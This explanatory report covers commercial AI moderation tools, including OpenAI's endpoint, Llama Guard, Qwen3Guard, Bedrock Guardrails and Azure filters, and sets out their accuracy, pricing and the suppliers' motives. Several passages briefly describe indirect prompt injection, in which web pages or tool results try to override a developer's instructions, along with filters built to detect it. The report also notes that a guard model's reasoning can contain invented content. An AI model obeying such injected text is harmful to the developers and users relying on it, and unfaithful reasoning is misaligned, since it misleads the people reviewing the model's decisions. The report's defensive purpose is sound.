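# AI labs as suppliers of safety tools to other developers: products, incentives and effects

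## The tools, their suppliers and their users

AI safety tools for developers are software products that screen the inputs and outputs of applications built on AI models. A typical tool checks whether a piece of text or an image belongs to a category of harmful content, such as hate speech or advice on making weapons. Many suppliers are AI labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Others are cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, which rent out computing power and access to models. The customers are developers, the companies or individuals who build an application on a model or tool that someone else made. Both a bank with a chatbot on its website and a student who releases a story-writing app count as developers.

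### One request and the places to check it

An online shop might run a customer-service assistant on a lab's model. When a customer, the end user, types a question, it goes to the shop's server, which adds the shop's own instructions and sends everything to the model, usually for a fee per token (a few characters of text). The reply returns the same way. Often a cloud company resells access to the model, so the shop may never deal with the lab. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, does this through a service named Bedrock, and the price list in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* covers 19 model makers, including Amazon.

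The shop can check the customer's message before it reaches the model, and the reply before it reaches the customer. An agent, meaning a model that can operate other software, gives the shop more to check, because it might look up an order, issue a refund or open a web page. Microsoft lists four points where its filters can scan an agent's work: the user's input, the tool call (the action and data the agent proposes to send to another program), the tool response (what that program returns) and the final output. Tool responses matter because a web page or an email can contain text that tries to override the developer's instructions, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. Each point has its own setting. In Microsoft's example, a developer turns on violence detection for an agent's input and output but sets nothing for tool calls or responses, so the filters don't scan those for violence.

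Safety checks can come from a company other than the one that made the model, so a single user's question can pass through four organisations. Google Cloud's *Model Armor* screens prompts and replies for OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Meta's models as well as Google's own. AWS also offers its filters for models that run elsewhere (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces an increase in service quota limits*, 2025). Anthropic advises customers to run a moderation API over every end-user prompt before it reaches its model, Claude, but names no supplier. For child safety, Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* makes developers responsible for safeguards on their own deployments and points them to outside suppliers such as Thorn, a child-protection nonprofit.

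### Three kinds of product

A developer sends text or images to a moderation API, which runs on the supplier's computers and returns scores for a list of harm categories. The list and its definitions are the tool's taxonomy. OpenAI offers a free moderation API that returns a yes-or-no flag and the model's confidence score, between 0 and 1, for each of 13 categories. A developer can also get the scores and a generated reply in one request.

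A guard model is a separate AI model that checks whether a prompt or a reply breaks a policy. Anyone can usually download and run its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. One example is Meta's Llama Guard 4. NVIDIA, the chipmaker, hosts a copy and describes it as a 12-billion-parameter classifier that takes text and images, labels them "safe" or "unsafe", and lists the categories that unsafe content violates.

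Safety toolkits bundle several checks. Microsoft sells one called Foundry Safety, which combines content filters, controls on agents, and red teaming (deliberate attacks on an application to find its weak points).

These categories overlap in practice. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced a downloadable guard model, which AWS now also offers as an online service, charged by the token. Anthropic's *Content moderation* is a guide to using Claude, a general-purpose model, as a moderator. The developer lists the forbidden categories in the request, and Claude returns a verdict. Both models work from a policy prompt, a written policy that the developer supplies at the time of use, instead of a taxonomy fixed in training.

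### Errors and thresholds

All these content filters are classifiers, which can flag acceptable content (a false positive) or miss harmful content (a false negative). Too many false positives lead to over-moderation, and too many false negatives to under-moderation. Anthropic's guide gives an example of content that could cause each error. A fan's comment that an actor "killed it" contains a violent word but no threat, while "you better hide. I am coming after you" is a threat that contains no violent word.

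Precision and recall measure how well a filter works. Suppose an application receives 10,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful, and the filter flags 120 messages, of which 80 are harmful. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, here 80 out of 120, or 67 per cent. Recall is the share of harmful messages that the filter flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80 per cent. The 40 false positives are only 0.4 per cent of the 9,900 harmless messages, but they make up a third of all flags. Any filter on ordinary traffic faces this problem, because most messages are harmless.

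The threshold is the score above which the developer treats content as harmful. Lowering it catches more harmful content but also blocks more innocent material. In an example from OpenAI's documentation, a still from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence. A children's app would want to block that image but a film archive would not, so OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy. Many developers will still start from a threshold someone else chose. Mozilla.ai's *OpenAI Moderation*, the manual for software that connects applications to the endpoint, gives a default of 0.5.

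A developer's choice of setting can greatly change how well a guard model scores. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a model from Alibaba's Qwen Team that sorts content into safe, unsafe and "controversial". Developers can treat controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The report gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into a number out of 100 that is high only when both are high. The largest version scores higher in loose mode on ToxicChat, a collection of user queries to a chatbot (82.8, against 68.9 in strict mode), but higher in strict mode on Aegis, another test set (91.4, against 76.0 in loose mode). The likeliest explanation is that the makers of safety datasets follow different policies, which is the reason the Qwen Team gives for conflicts between labels in general.

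### The main offers in late 2026

The eight suppliers in the table are different kinds of company. OpenAI and Anthropic are primarily AI labs. Meta is a social-media company with a lab, and it offers its tools as a free set called *Llama Protections*. Amazon and Microsoft train models but are more cloud companies than labs, since they mainly sell developers hosting, including for other companies' models. Microsoft bills its filters like any other cloud service, with a free monthly allowance and then a charge by volume. Google and Alibaba are both cloud companies and labs.

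NVIDIA, which earns its money from chips, built its guard model, *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* (2026), by fine-tuning Google's Gemma. The model therefore carries Google's terms of use as well as its own open licence. A developer who uses the ready-packaged version is also bound by NVIDIA's software licence, according to NVIDIA's catalogue entry for *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* (2026).

| Supplier | Main offer | Price | Licence | Who runs it |
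|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Moderation endpoint | Free | Proprietary | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-safeguard (guard model, two sizes) | Free download | Apache 2.0 | Developer or a host |
| Google Cloud | Model Armor | 2 million tokens a month free, then $0.10 per million | Proprietary | Google |
| Meta | Llama Guard 4 (guard model) | Free download | Llama 4 Community License | Developer or a host |
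| Microsoft | Azure AI Content Safety, the filters behind Foundry's guardrails | 5,000 text records a month free, then a charge per 1,000 | Proprietary | Microsoft |
| AWS | Bedrock Guardrails | $0.15 per 1,000 text units for content filters | Proprietary | Amazon |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety (guard model) | Free download | OpenMDW-1.1 plus Google's Gemma terms | Developer or a host |
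| Anthropic | Claude as moderator | By the token; from $0.10 per million input tokens | Proprietary | Anthropic |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Qwen3Guard (guard model, three sizes) | Free download | Apache 2.0 | Developer or a host |

Amazon's text unit and Microsoft's text record each hold up to 1,000 characters. AWS gives the example of a support chatbot that handles 1,000 queries an hour, each with a 200-character question and a 1,500-character answer. Content filters alone would cost $0.45 an hour, and adding a filter for topics the developer wants to exclude would double that. Model Armor would check the same traffic for about $0.05 an hour once the free allowance has run out, and OpenAI's endpoint would check it for free, though the three services do not check for the same things.

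General-purpose models have a much wider price range. Anthropic estimates that a social network with a billion short posts a month would pay $3,610 to screen them with Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, and $180,500 with Claude Opus 5. Those estimates cover only the text of the posts and the verdicts on flagged ones, so the policy prompt that must accompany each request would add to them. Guard models are free to download, but the developer then pays for the machines to run them or pays a host.

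### Why giving away counts as selling

Many of the tools in the table are free, but it makes sense to treat supplying any of them as trade, because a supplier can benefit without charging. Google's and Microsoft's free allowances lead into paid use of the same service. NVIDIA publishes its NeMo Guardrails toolkit as open source and offers the packaged service free for research, development and testing, the stages before an application earns money. Meta presents its tools as something to use when building with Llama, its own family of models. OpenAI said it released gpt-oss-safeguard as a preview partly to get feedback from safety researchers and developers.

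The prices of paid tools can also fall towards zero. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024) announced an 80 per cent cut for content filters. The filters now cost $0.15 per 1,000 text units, which implies an earlier price of $0.75. AWS presumably expects to earn the money elsewhere, most obviously from the models that the filters protect.

Some donations leave the supplier with less control over the tool. In 2026, Anthropic handed Petri, its open-source program for testing how models behave, to a nonprofit called Meridian Labs so that the rest of the industry would see the results as neutral. Anthropic still stands to gain, because a test is more useful when other companies trust it.

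### From comment scores to written policies

The trade is about a decade old. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched Perspective API in 2017 to score online comments for toxicity; the service ends on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. OpenAI opened its moderation endpoint in 2022 and described the method in a paper by Markov and colleagues, *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*. Both were online services with the supplier's categories built in. Meta released the first Llama Guard as a downloadable model in 2023, and Google's ShieldGemma followed in 2024. Later models let developers write the rules. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, takes the developer's own policy as an input, so a gaming forum can have it look for posts about cheating and a review site for fake reviews. NVIDIA released a small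 model of the same kind a month later, described in *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B* (2026), and its June 2026 guard model accepts either a built-in taxonomy or a custom policy. The older kind of classifier is still in use, and OpenAI acknowledges that one trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

### Four claims about the effects

Whether this trade benefits anyone besides the suppliers depends on four claims. All four could be true, and evidence for one does not settle the others.

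1. The tools raise the level of protection across the industry, because developers who could not have built a filter can now get one cheaply or for nothing.
2. They create dependence on suppliers who can change or withdraw a tool alone, and they create shared failures, because applications with the same filter miss the same cases.
3. They define safety in ways that suit the supplier, whose taxonomy and default settings carry over into other companies' products.
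4. They move liability onto the developer, who picks the threshold, accepts the terms and answers to the end user when harmful content gets through.

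## How the tools work and what they leave to the developer

A safety filter returns a label or score, and someone then has to decide what happens to the message. How much the developer has to decide depends on the tool's design.

### A classifier with fixed categories

OpenAI's endpoint runs a model called omni-moderation, which accepts text, an image or both. Besides the overall flag and the 13 scores, it returns a flag for each category and indicates whether the text or the image triggered it. There are six broad categories (harassment, hate, illicit advice, self-harm, sexual content and violence), each with one or two narrower ones, such as hate that includes threats. Only six of the 13 categories work on images. If a developer sends an image alone, OpenAI returns a score of 0 for the other seven, including hate and sexual content involving minors, which looks much like a clean result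 but means the model did not check.

A classifier of this kind learns from thousands of texts that people have sorted into safe and unsafe according to a written policy. Training adjusts the model until its output matches their labels. The policy itself is never part of the input, as OpenAI points out, so the model has to infer the rules from what the unsafe examples have in common and must be retrained when a rule changes.

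Training examples are hard to find because harmful messages are rare. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found self-harm in 0.04 per cent of the user prompts they sampled, or about four in 10,000, and threatening hate in 0.017 per cent. To find more examples, the team used active learning, in which the current model helps choose what people label next. In each round, the team took a large random batch of real traffic, masked personal information and scored the texts with the latest model. They then picked some texts at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the model was least certain. People labelled these texts, and the team retrained the model on them. For rare categories, this method found up to 22 times more harmful examples than random sampling.

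To find mistakes in the human labels, the team split the training data in half, trained a separate model on each half and used each model to score the half it had not seen. Auditors then checked a sample of the texts where the model and the label disagreed. If more than 30 per cent of the sampled labels were wrong, people relabelled all the disputed texts.

Where real examples were scarce or misleading, the team added artificial ones. An early version of the classifier rated the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence. The team added 69,000 artificial sentences that aimed the same insults at either groups of people or objects, such as a black blanket. This reduced the problem and raised the average AUPRC for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551.

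AUPRC stands for the area under the precision-recall curve. Every possible threshold gives a classifier one precision and one recall. Plotting precision against recall for all thresholds produces a curve, and the area beneath it is 1 if some threshold catches everything harmful and nothing else. A classifier that gave out scores at random would get an area roughly equal to the share of harmful content in the test set. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives these figures for the current model on text:

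| Broad category | AUPRC | Narrower categories |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.950 | Involving minors 0.872 |
| Violence | 0.875 | Graphic 0.822 |
| Self-harm | 0.841 | Intent 0.826; instructions 0.673 |
| Harassment | 0.832 | Threatening 0.637 |
| Hate | 0.790 | Threatening 0.711 |
| Illicit advice | 0.747 | Violent 0.725 |

In every row, the classifier scores lower on the narrower and usually more serious category. Part of the gap may arise because the same classifier tends to get a lower AUPRC when harmful examples are rarer. OpenAI published the sheet in June 2026, but the model and tests date from 26 September 2024. The sheet has no accuracy figures for images. AUPRC also summarises performance across all thresholds, so developers cannot use it to work out how the classifier will perform at the one they use.

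OpenAI also calibrated the model's scores at launch, according to its *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024). A calibrated score approximates the probability that a message breaks the policy, so about 80 of every 100 messages that score 0.8 should be violations. The calibration may not hold for an application whose traffic differs from OpenAI's data, so developers still have to test thresholds on their own messages. They also have to retest them periodically, because OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind the endpoint.

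### Guard models and written rules

Llama Guard takes its categories from the request. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, fine-tuned on requests with four parts: an instruction to assess either the user or the assistant, a numbered list of categories with descriptions, the conversation, and the format for the answer. The verdict begins with "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of that word serves as a score, so a developer can set a threshold here too. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The reply is unsafe because it counts as criminal planning, although the question is safe. None of the moderation tools available at the time distinguished between the user and the assistant.

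The model was still trained on a particular taxonomy. Meta's in-house testers labelled 13,997 prompts, each with a reply, using six harm categories. Of these prompts, 3,915 were about criminal planning and only 89 about suicide or self-harm. In some training examples, Inan and colleagues deleted the violated categories from the list and changed the correct answer to "safe". This taught the model to apply only the categories in the request, so developers can substitute their own, but the training is likely to help less the further those are from the original six.

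The current version, Llama Guard 4, has a built-in list based on one from MLCommons, an industry consortium, according to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*. In Meta's in-house tests, which NVIDIA also reports, the model caught 69 per cent of unsafe replies in English and wrongly flagged 11 per cent of safe ones. Across seven other languages, it caught an average of 43 per cent and wrongly flagged an average of 3 per cent. Results on test sets from outside Meta may well differ.

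Qwen3Guard also has trained categories, and its "controversial" label lets the developer decide borderline cases. The Qwen Team trained a strict and a lenient version of the model on differently balanced data, then applied the label to texts that the two versions classified differently. The label therefore marks texts near the model's own boundary between safe and unsafe, which are not necessarily the texts people disagree about.

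OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard applies the policy that the developer writes in the prompt and has no fixed list of categories, so a developer can change a rule by editing the policy. The model generates a chain of reasoning before its verdict. OpenAI developed the method for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. The larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard has 117 billion parameters and fits on one H100, an NVIDIA data-centre chip. OpenAI also offers a smaller version for developers who need faster answers, and both versions have three levels of reasoning effort.

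Reading the reasoning can help a developer find the cause of a wrong verdict, such as a vague clause in the policy. But the reasoning is a poor basis for explaining a decision to the person affected. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) warns that the reasoning can contain invented content, including language that does not reflect the policy in the request. OpenAI also says the raw reasoning is not meant for general users.

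The same report includes a hard test in which the model had to apply several policies to each text at once and got credit only if every verdict was right. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard scored 46.3 per cent, against 52.2 per cent for OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner and 43.2 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking, one of its main general-purpose models at the time. These scores understate how accurate the models were on each policy. OpenAI does not give the number of policies, but if there were five and errors were independent, a model that was right 86 per cent of the time on each would score only 47 per cent.

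OpenAI's 2022 moderation set and ToxicChat are public datasets that require a single verdict per text. The larger model got F1 scores of 82.9 and 79.3 on them, and the largest Qwen3Guard got 81.3 and 82.8 in loose mode. The two models are about equal on these datasets, although each company chose the policy or mode that its own model used.

gpt-oss-safeguard performs worse than well-trained classifiers on some complex risks. It also needs too much time and computing power to check everything on a large platform. OpenAI handles this internally by running small, fast classifiers first and sending only what they flag to Safety Reasoner. It sometimes sends a reply while the slower check is still running and intervenes if the check finds a problem. Even so, safety reasoning has used as much as 16 per cent of total computing power in some of OpenAI's launches.

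### Checking a reply while the model writes it

Most chatbots show a reply as the model produces it. If a filter needs the whole reply, the developer must either make the user wait or show unchecked text. OpenAI's endpoint has this problem because the scores for a streamed reply arrive only once the reply is complete. A developer could send the growing reply to a guard model every few words, but the guard model would have to reprocess all the earlier text each time.

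The Qwen Team built a second version of Qwen3Guard to avoid this. It attaches two small classifiers to the last layer of a language model, one for the user's prompt and one for the reply. The reply classifier labels each token as it arrives, without reprocessing the earlier ones. In its tests, the Qwen Team counted a reply as flagged only after two tokens in a row were labeled unsafe or controversial, so that a single odd token would not cut off a reply.

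To train this version, the team needed to know where each harmful reply becomes harmful, and people rarely agree on the exact word. The team therefore cut each reply off at successive tokens and had several language models continue it. They marked the turning point at the first token where at least 85 per cent of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and a separate model judged the text up to that point unsafe in itself. The second check is needed because language models sometimes continue a harmless opening in a harmful way.

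The team then tested the system on 813 replies in which people had marked the first harmful sentence. The first flag fell within that sentence in about 86 per cent of cases. Replies that included the model's reasoning were harder, and the system detected the harmful content within the first 128 tokens in only about 67 per cent of cases. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* puts the average loss of accuracy at around two points compared with the version that processes whole replies. Other researchers now use the system as a baseline for their own. *Predict, Don't React* (2026), for example, compares it with a method that forecasts whether a reply will become harmful.

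### A cloud toolkit from end to end

AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists the filters a developer can combine. Content filters cover hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks, which are attempts to override the developer's instructions. The developer can also describe topics to exclude and list exact words to block, such as profanities or competitors' names. A privacy filter detects personal data such as addresses and dates of birth, and two further checks deal with factual errors.

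A bank might switch on the content, topic and privacy filters for its chatbot. When a customer's message arrives, all the filters check it at the same time, which is faster than running them in turn. If any of them blocks the message, the customer gets a refusal that the bank wrote in advance, and the bank pays for the check but not for the model. Otherwise the message goes to the model, and the filters then check the reply. They can replace the whole reply with the refusal or mask only the personal data, such as a phone number. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, if the filters block a reply, the bank still pays for the model's work on it.

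The filters check the model's final answer but not its reasoning. If the application adds search results or documents to the prompt, the developer can tag the customer's own words so that the input check covers only those. That probably reduces false alarms, but the check would then miss an instruction hidden in a document.

Microsoft has a separate detector for such hidden instructions. Its optional Spotlighting feature rewrites documents in base64, a code that turns any data into plain characters, so that the model gives the documents less weight than the user's request. Microsoft acknowledges that the model sometimes mentions the encoding to users who never asked about it.

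Developers who move between the AWS and Microsoft products have to check the settings, because the same word can have opposite effects. AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* describes a setting for the amount of filtering, which can be none, low, medium or high, so "high" filters the most. On Microsoft's service, the level sets how severe content must be before it is flagged, so "high" flags only the worst content and "low" flags much more. Microsoft's guide mistakenly reverses the labels, calling "low" the least restrictive setting.

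### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose 1 per cent of 100,000 messages are harmful, and a filter catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. It produces 900 correct flags from the 1,000 harmful messages and 4,950 wrong ones from the 99,000 harmless messages. Only about 15 per cent of the flags are right. In general, if *b* is the share of messages that are harmful, *r* is recall and *f* is the share of harmless messages that the filter wrongly flags, then:

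precision = (*b* × *r*) / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

When *b* is small, even a low *f* produces more wrong flags than right ones. Raising the threshold improves precision but lowers recall. The middle row below shows the filter just described. The other two rows show the same filter at other thresholds, using invented but plausible figures.

| Threshold | Harmful messages caught | Harmful messages missed | Harmless messages flagged | Share of flags that are right |
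|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 970 | 30 | 11,880 | 8% |
| Middle | 900 | 100 | 4,950 | 15% |
| High | 700 | 300 | 990 | 41% |

A crisis-support service would probably accept thousands of extra false alarms to catch 70 more messages from people at risk, but a forum for crime novelists would not, because the false alarms would block much of its members' fiction.

Real filters can do worse. By Meta's English figures for Llama Guard 4, about 6 per cent of its flags would be right if 1 per cent of content were again harmful. Some categories of harmful content are also much rarer than 1 per cent. At the rate of self-harm that Markov and colleagues found, 100,000 prompts would include 40 cases. The filter in the middle row would catch 36 of them and raise 4,998 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right. For half its flags to be right, the filter could wrongly flag only about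 0.036 per cent of harmless prompts, instead of 5 per cent.

This arithmetic is a good argument for OpenAI's practice of running a fast classifier first and a slower model second. The filter in the middle row cuts 100,000 messages to 5,850, which is few enough for a slower model to check. If the slower model also caught 90 per cent of the harmful messages in that group and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the others, it would leave 810 correct flags and about 250 wrong ones, so 77 per cent of the flags would be correct. The real gain is likely to be smaller, because a message that misleads one model will often mislead another.

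### What the developer still has to do

OpenAI's guide tells developers not to treat a score as an automatic decision to block. A model's refusal, for instance, can itself trigger a flag because it may discuss the harmful thing the user asked for. The developer therefore has to choose an action as well as a threshold. The application might block a flagged message, send it to a human reviewer, log it but let it through, or restrict an account that keeps sending similar ones. Developers can set AWS's and Microsoft's filters either to block content or only to record that they detected it.

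Suppliers do provide some default settings. For text models, Microsoft by default sets a medium threshold for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, and checks prompts for attempts to override instructions. Microsoft says its filter for personal data covers only replies and is off until the developer turns it on. Developers need Microsoft's approval to turn the harm filters off.

Developers also have to plan for the filter failing to run. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* explains that if the filtering system is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered. The only sign is an error message inside a response that otherwise reports success. OpenAI's service can also return an error in place of scores. Unless the developer writes code to check for these errors, the application would seem to work normally. The developer also has to decide whether the application should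 stop or continue unprotected when an error occurs.

At 30 seconds each, the 5,850 flags in the example would take one person about 49 hours to review. Few small developers could pay for that much review for every 100,000 messages, so many will presumably block flagged messages automatically, whatever OpenAI advises. That would block the 4,950 harmless messages that were flagged by mistake.

Those people need a way to appeal. In practice the developer has to provide it, because they usually have no relationship with the supplier and may not know which filter the application uses. The developer needs a record of the message, the score and the threshold, and a person with authority to reverse the decision. AWS lets developers write the refusal that users see, which could at least tell them where to complain.

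A moderation score is not enough for reporting serious harm to the authorities. OpenAI tells developers never to submit known images of child sexual abuse, and not to send suspected ones to omni-moderation, its ordinary moderation model. It has a separate image classifier, but only approved organisations can use it. A small developer without approval has to find another way to check images and work out whom to notify if one is illegal.

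## Why a lab would give away or sell safety tools

When OpenAI launched its free moderation endpoint in 2022, it described the tool as part of its commitment to making the AI ecosystem safer (*New and improved content moderation tooling*). It used nearly the same words in its June 2026 data sheet. This explanation may be sincere, but a company with purely commercial motives would say the same thing. The terms of the offer are better evidence of motive, because generous terms cost money. They include the tool's price and licence, how well the supplier maintains it, and whether it works with rivals' models.

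### Six motives and what each predicts

A lab that wanted only to prevent harm would want every application to have a good filter, including those built on other companies' models. It would charge little or nothing for its filters and attach few conditions. It would also put most of its work into preventing the worst harms, even if no customer paid for that.

Protecting its reputation gives a lab a narrower reason to supply safety tools. When a chatbot on a shop's website insults a customer, news reports are likely to name the lab whose model wrote the insult, so the shop's mistake damages the lab's reputation, an effect called reputation spillover. A lab can reduce this risk by giving its own customers a filter, but it has much less reason to filter the output of a rival's model.

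A filter can also help to sell the model. Two products are complements if people use them together, like printers and ink, so that a lower price for one increases sales of the other. Many developers won't launch a chatbot without a filter. Suppose a lab earns $2,000 after costs on every million requests to its model, and a filter would cost it $100 per million to run. Giving the filter away pays off once it brings in a little over 5 per cent more traffic. (The figures are invented, but a small classifier usually costs far less to run than a large model.)

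A supplier with a platform motive offers safety tools to win developers' future business. A developer who opens an account to use a free filter and connects it to an application is more likely to buy the supplier's other products later. This gives the supplier a reason to check output from rivals' models too, since that brings in rivals' customers.

A supplier may also hope to influence regulators and standards. Governments may see less need to require filters if labs already give them away, or may write their rules around existing tools. A supplier with this aim would want to release a free, well-documented tool and work with respected partners.

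The simplest motive is revenue from the tool itself.

| Motive | Price | Licence | Upkeep | Rivals' models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing harm | Free or at cost | Few restrictions | Goes where the harm is greatest | Covered equally |
| Protecting reputation | Free for the lab's own output | Any | Keeps pace with the lab's new models | Little reason to cover them |
| Selling a complement | Free or cheap with the paid model | Usually proprietary | Good enough to reassure buyers | Little reason to cover them |
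| Building a platform | Free at first, with better terms for bigger customers | Proprietary, behind an account | Good enough to keep developers | Covered, to attract rivals' customers |
| Influencing rules | Free | Open | Strongest when rules are under debate | Covered, because a standard has to suit everyone |
| Earning revenue | Above cost | Proprietary | Regular, to match competitors | Covered, to reach more buyers |

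Reputation and complement sales look almost the same in the table, but they differ on whether developers may switch the filter off. Careless developers are the most likely to cause a scandal, so a lab worried about its reputation would make the filter hard to remove, while a lab that only wanted sales would let customers choose. Microsoft requires approval before developers turn off its harm filters, which looks more like protecting its reputation. OpenAI leaves its endpoint optional, although by default it also keeps logs of API use to detect abuse.

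### OpenAI's free endpoint

At launch, the endpoint was free only for content from OpenAI's own API. OpenAI's announcement ruled out monitoring other traffic, although SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI improves its AI-powered content filter and makes it free to use* (2022) reported that OpenAI would check it for a fee. Both accounts fit a lab concerned with its own model. OpenAI said the filter made products less likely to produce "the wrong thing", which is a reputation motive. It also said the filter would let people use AI with confidence in sensitive settings such as education, where they otherwise could not, which is a complement motive. Inworld, an early customer that makes virtual characters, could work on its characters instead of building a classifier.

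OpenAI later dropped the restriction. In a thread on its developer forum, *Can I use Open AI Moderation API agaist non-Open AI content?*, users noticed that OpenAI had removed the ban on other uses from its documentation and now described the endpoint as free "for most developers". In the same edit, OpenAI replaced references to its usage policies with the phrase "potentially harmful". In September 2024, it announced that its new moderation model was free for all developers, although some users had guessed that it would start charging for outside traffic.

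Harm prevention or the platform motive would explain why OpenAI would check a rival's output for free, but reputation and complement sales would not. The usage limits point towards the platform motive. According to OpenAI's *omni-moderation*, an account on the free tier can make 250 requests a minute and 5,000 a day. The highest tier allows 5,000 a minute with no daily limit, and accounts move up as they send more requests and spend more on OpenAI's API. A support chatbot that handles 1,000 queries an hour, an example AWS gives, would use up the free daily allowance in five hours, even if the developer sent each question and answer in one request. A developer running such a chatbot on an Anthropic model would therefore probably have to spend money with OpenAI to keep the filter running all day. The limits also have an innocent explanation, since they prevent abuse and spending is a rough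 sign that an account is genuine.

The option to get scores and a reply in one request also favours OpenAI's own customers, since developers who use a rival's model have to make a separate call.

OpenAI's upkeep of its moderation model is the hardest thing to reconcile with a strong concern for safety. The newest version OpenAI lists dates from September 2024 and is built on GPT-4o. The sample code in OpenAI's current guide pairs it with GPT-6.2 Astra, a far newer model. In 2024, OpenAI said it was working to extend image checks to more categories, but they still cover the same six. The 2024 upgrade showed how much a new version could help. In OpenAI's test of 40 languages, it improved on the old model by 42 per cent overall and did better in 98 per cent of the languages.

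A lab determined to prevent harm across the industry would probably have repeated that work within two years. So would a lab that relied on the endpoint to protect its reputation, but OpenAI has other means. Its main reasoning models now learn its safety policies directly, and it runs its internal Safety Reasoner on output from its own products. The slow upkeep fits best with the endpoint being a complement or a platform, because a developer choosing a model will notice that a free filter exists but is much less likely to notice that it detects threats poorly.

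Child safety is an exception. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends detection tools from Google, Meta and Thorn, and warns that OpenAI's own endpoint is not a substitute for them. Sending developers to competitors doesn't help OpenAI's sales, so the natural explanation is that OpenAI wants to prevent harm. This explanation may not apply to other kinds of harm, because child sexual abuse material is illegal and companies have long shared tools to detect it.

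### Moderation traffic as training data

A lab that gives away a filter might still gain data from the developers who use it. The supplier of a moderation API receives the kind of rare harmful messages that Markov and colleagues had to search for, which would be valuable for training.

OpenAI's terms largely rule this out. According to OpenAI's *Your data*, the company has not trained its models on data sent to its API since 1 March 2023 unless the customer opts in. It keeps most requests to its paid models for up to 30 days, but it does not keep requests to the moderation endpoint, even to detect abuse. Model requests that also ask for moderation scores presumably come under the 30-day rule, and OpenAI's logs of them can include its classifiers' results.

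OpenAI trained its current moderation model partly on what it calls "de-identified real-world data", but it does not name the products the data came from. ChatGPT conversations, traffic from before March 2023 or data from API customers who opted in would all be compatible with the present terms. Data collection was therefore a plausible motive for opening the endpoint in 2022, but it is a poor explanation for keeping the endpoint free now. It is an even poorer explanation for offering downloadable guard models, because the supplier never sees the text that developers check on their own machines.

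### A guard model under an open licence

The terms of gpt-oss-safeguard are much closer to what a lab would choose if it wanted to prevent harm. Under the Apache 2.0 licence, anyone can use and modify the model for free, including on the output of other companies' models. ROOST, an organisation that promotes open-source safety tools, worked with OpenAI on the release and stressed in *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* that nobody can withdraw the model. OpenAI gave up any chance of charging for access or reserving the model for its own customers.

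A wish to influence regulators would explain the same terms. OpenAI and ROOST presented the model at the Paris Peace Forum, an international affairs conference better suited to meeting policymakers than developers. Their panel included OpenAI's vice president of product policy and the Nobel Peace laureate Maria Ressa. However, the partners also planned a hackathon in San Francisco for potential users, which a company interested only in policy would have had less reason to do.

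OpenAI also gave up fairly little by releasing the model, since the method already existed and the company kept its internal version, Safety Reasoner, private. A company with only a mild interest in safety might have done the same. Continued upkeep would be stronger evidence of commitment to safety, because it costs money every year. OpenAI promised to keep improving the model with ROOST's community of users, but the Apache licence does not require it to.

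### A filter billed by volume

Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, a proprietary filter that AWS charges for by volume, looks like a product meant to earn revenue. But AWS cut the price by 80 per cent in 2024, which makes that less certain. Its costs may have fallen by as much, or competition may have forced the cut, but it is just as likely that AWS treats the filter as a complement to the services it rents out.

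Support for rivals' models is good evidence about OpenAI's motives but not about AWS's. When OpenAI checks Claude's output, it helps a competitor's customer. AWS resells other companies' models, so a filter that works with all of them helps AWS's sales. A developer whose model runs elsewhere is also a potential hosting customer. Only AWS's internal figures could show whether the filter makes a profit on its own.

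### Security products

Labs have a clearer route to revenue in security, which companies are used to paying for. In March 2026, OpenAI announced a deal, not yet closed, to acquire Promptfoo, a company whose software attacks AI applications to find their weak points. OpenAI did not disclose the price, but investors had valued Promptfoo at $119 million the year before, according to Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026). OpenAI planned to build Promptfoo's tests into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents, and to add records that companies could use to meet compliance requirements.

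This plan fits the platform and revenue motives. OpenAI also promised to continue Promptfoo's open-source version, which outsiders could use to judge its motives. If OpenAI mainly wants safer applications, the open version should keep pace with the one in Frontier and work equally well on applications that use Anthropic's or Google's models. The deal also creates a conflict of interest, because OpenAI would own a tool that companies might use to test OpenAI's models. Anthropic avoided this conflict by giving Petri to a nonprofit.

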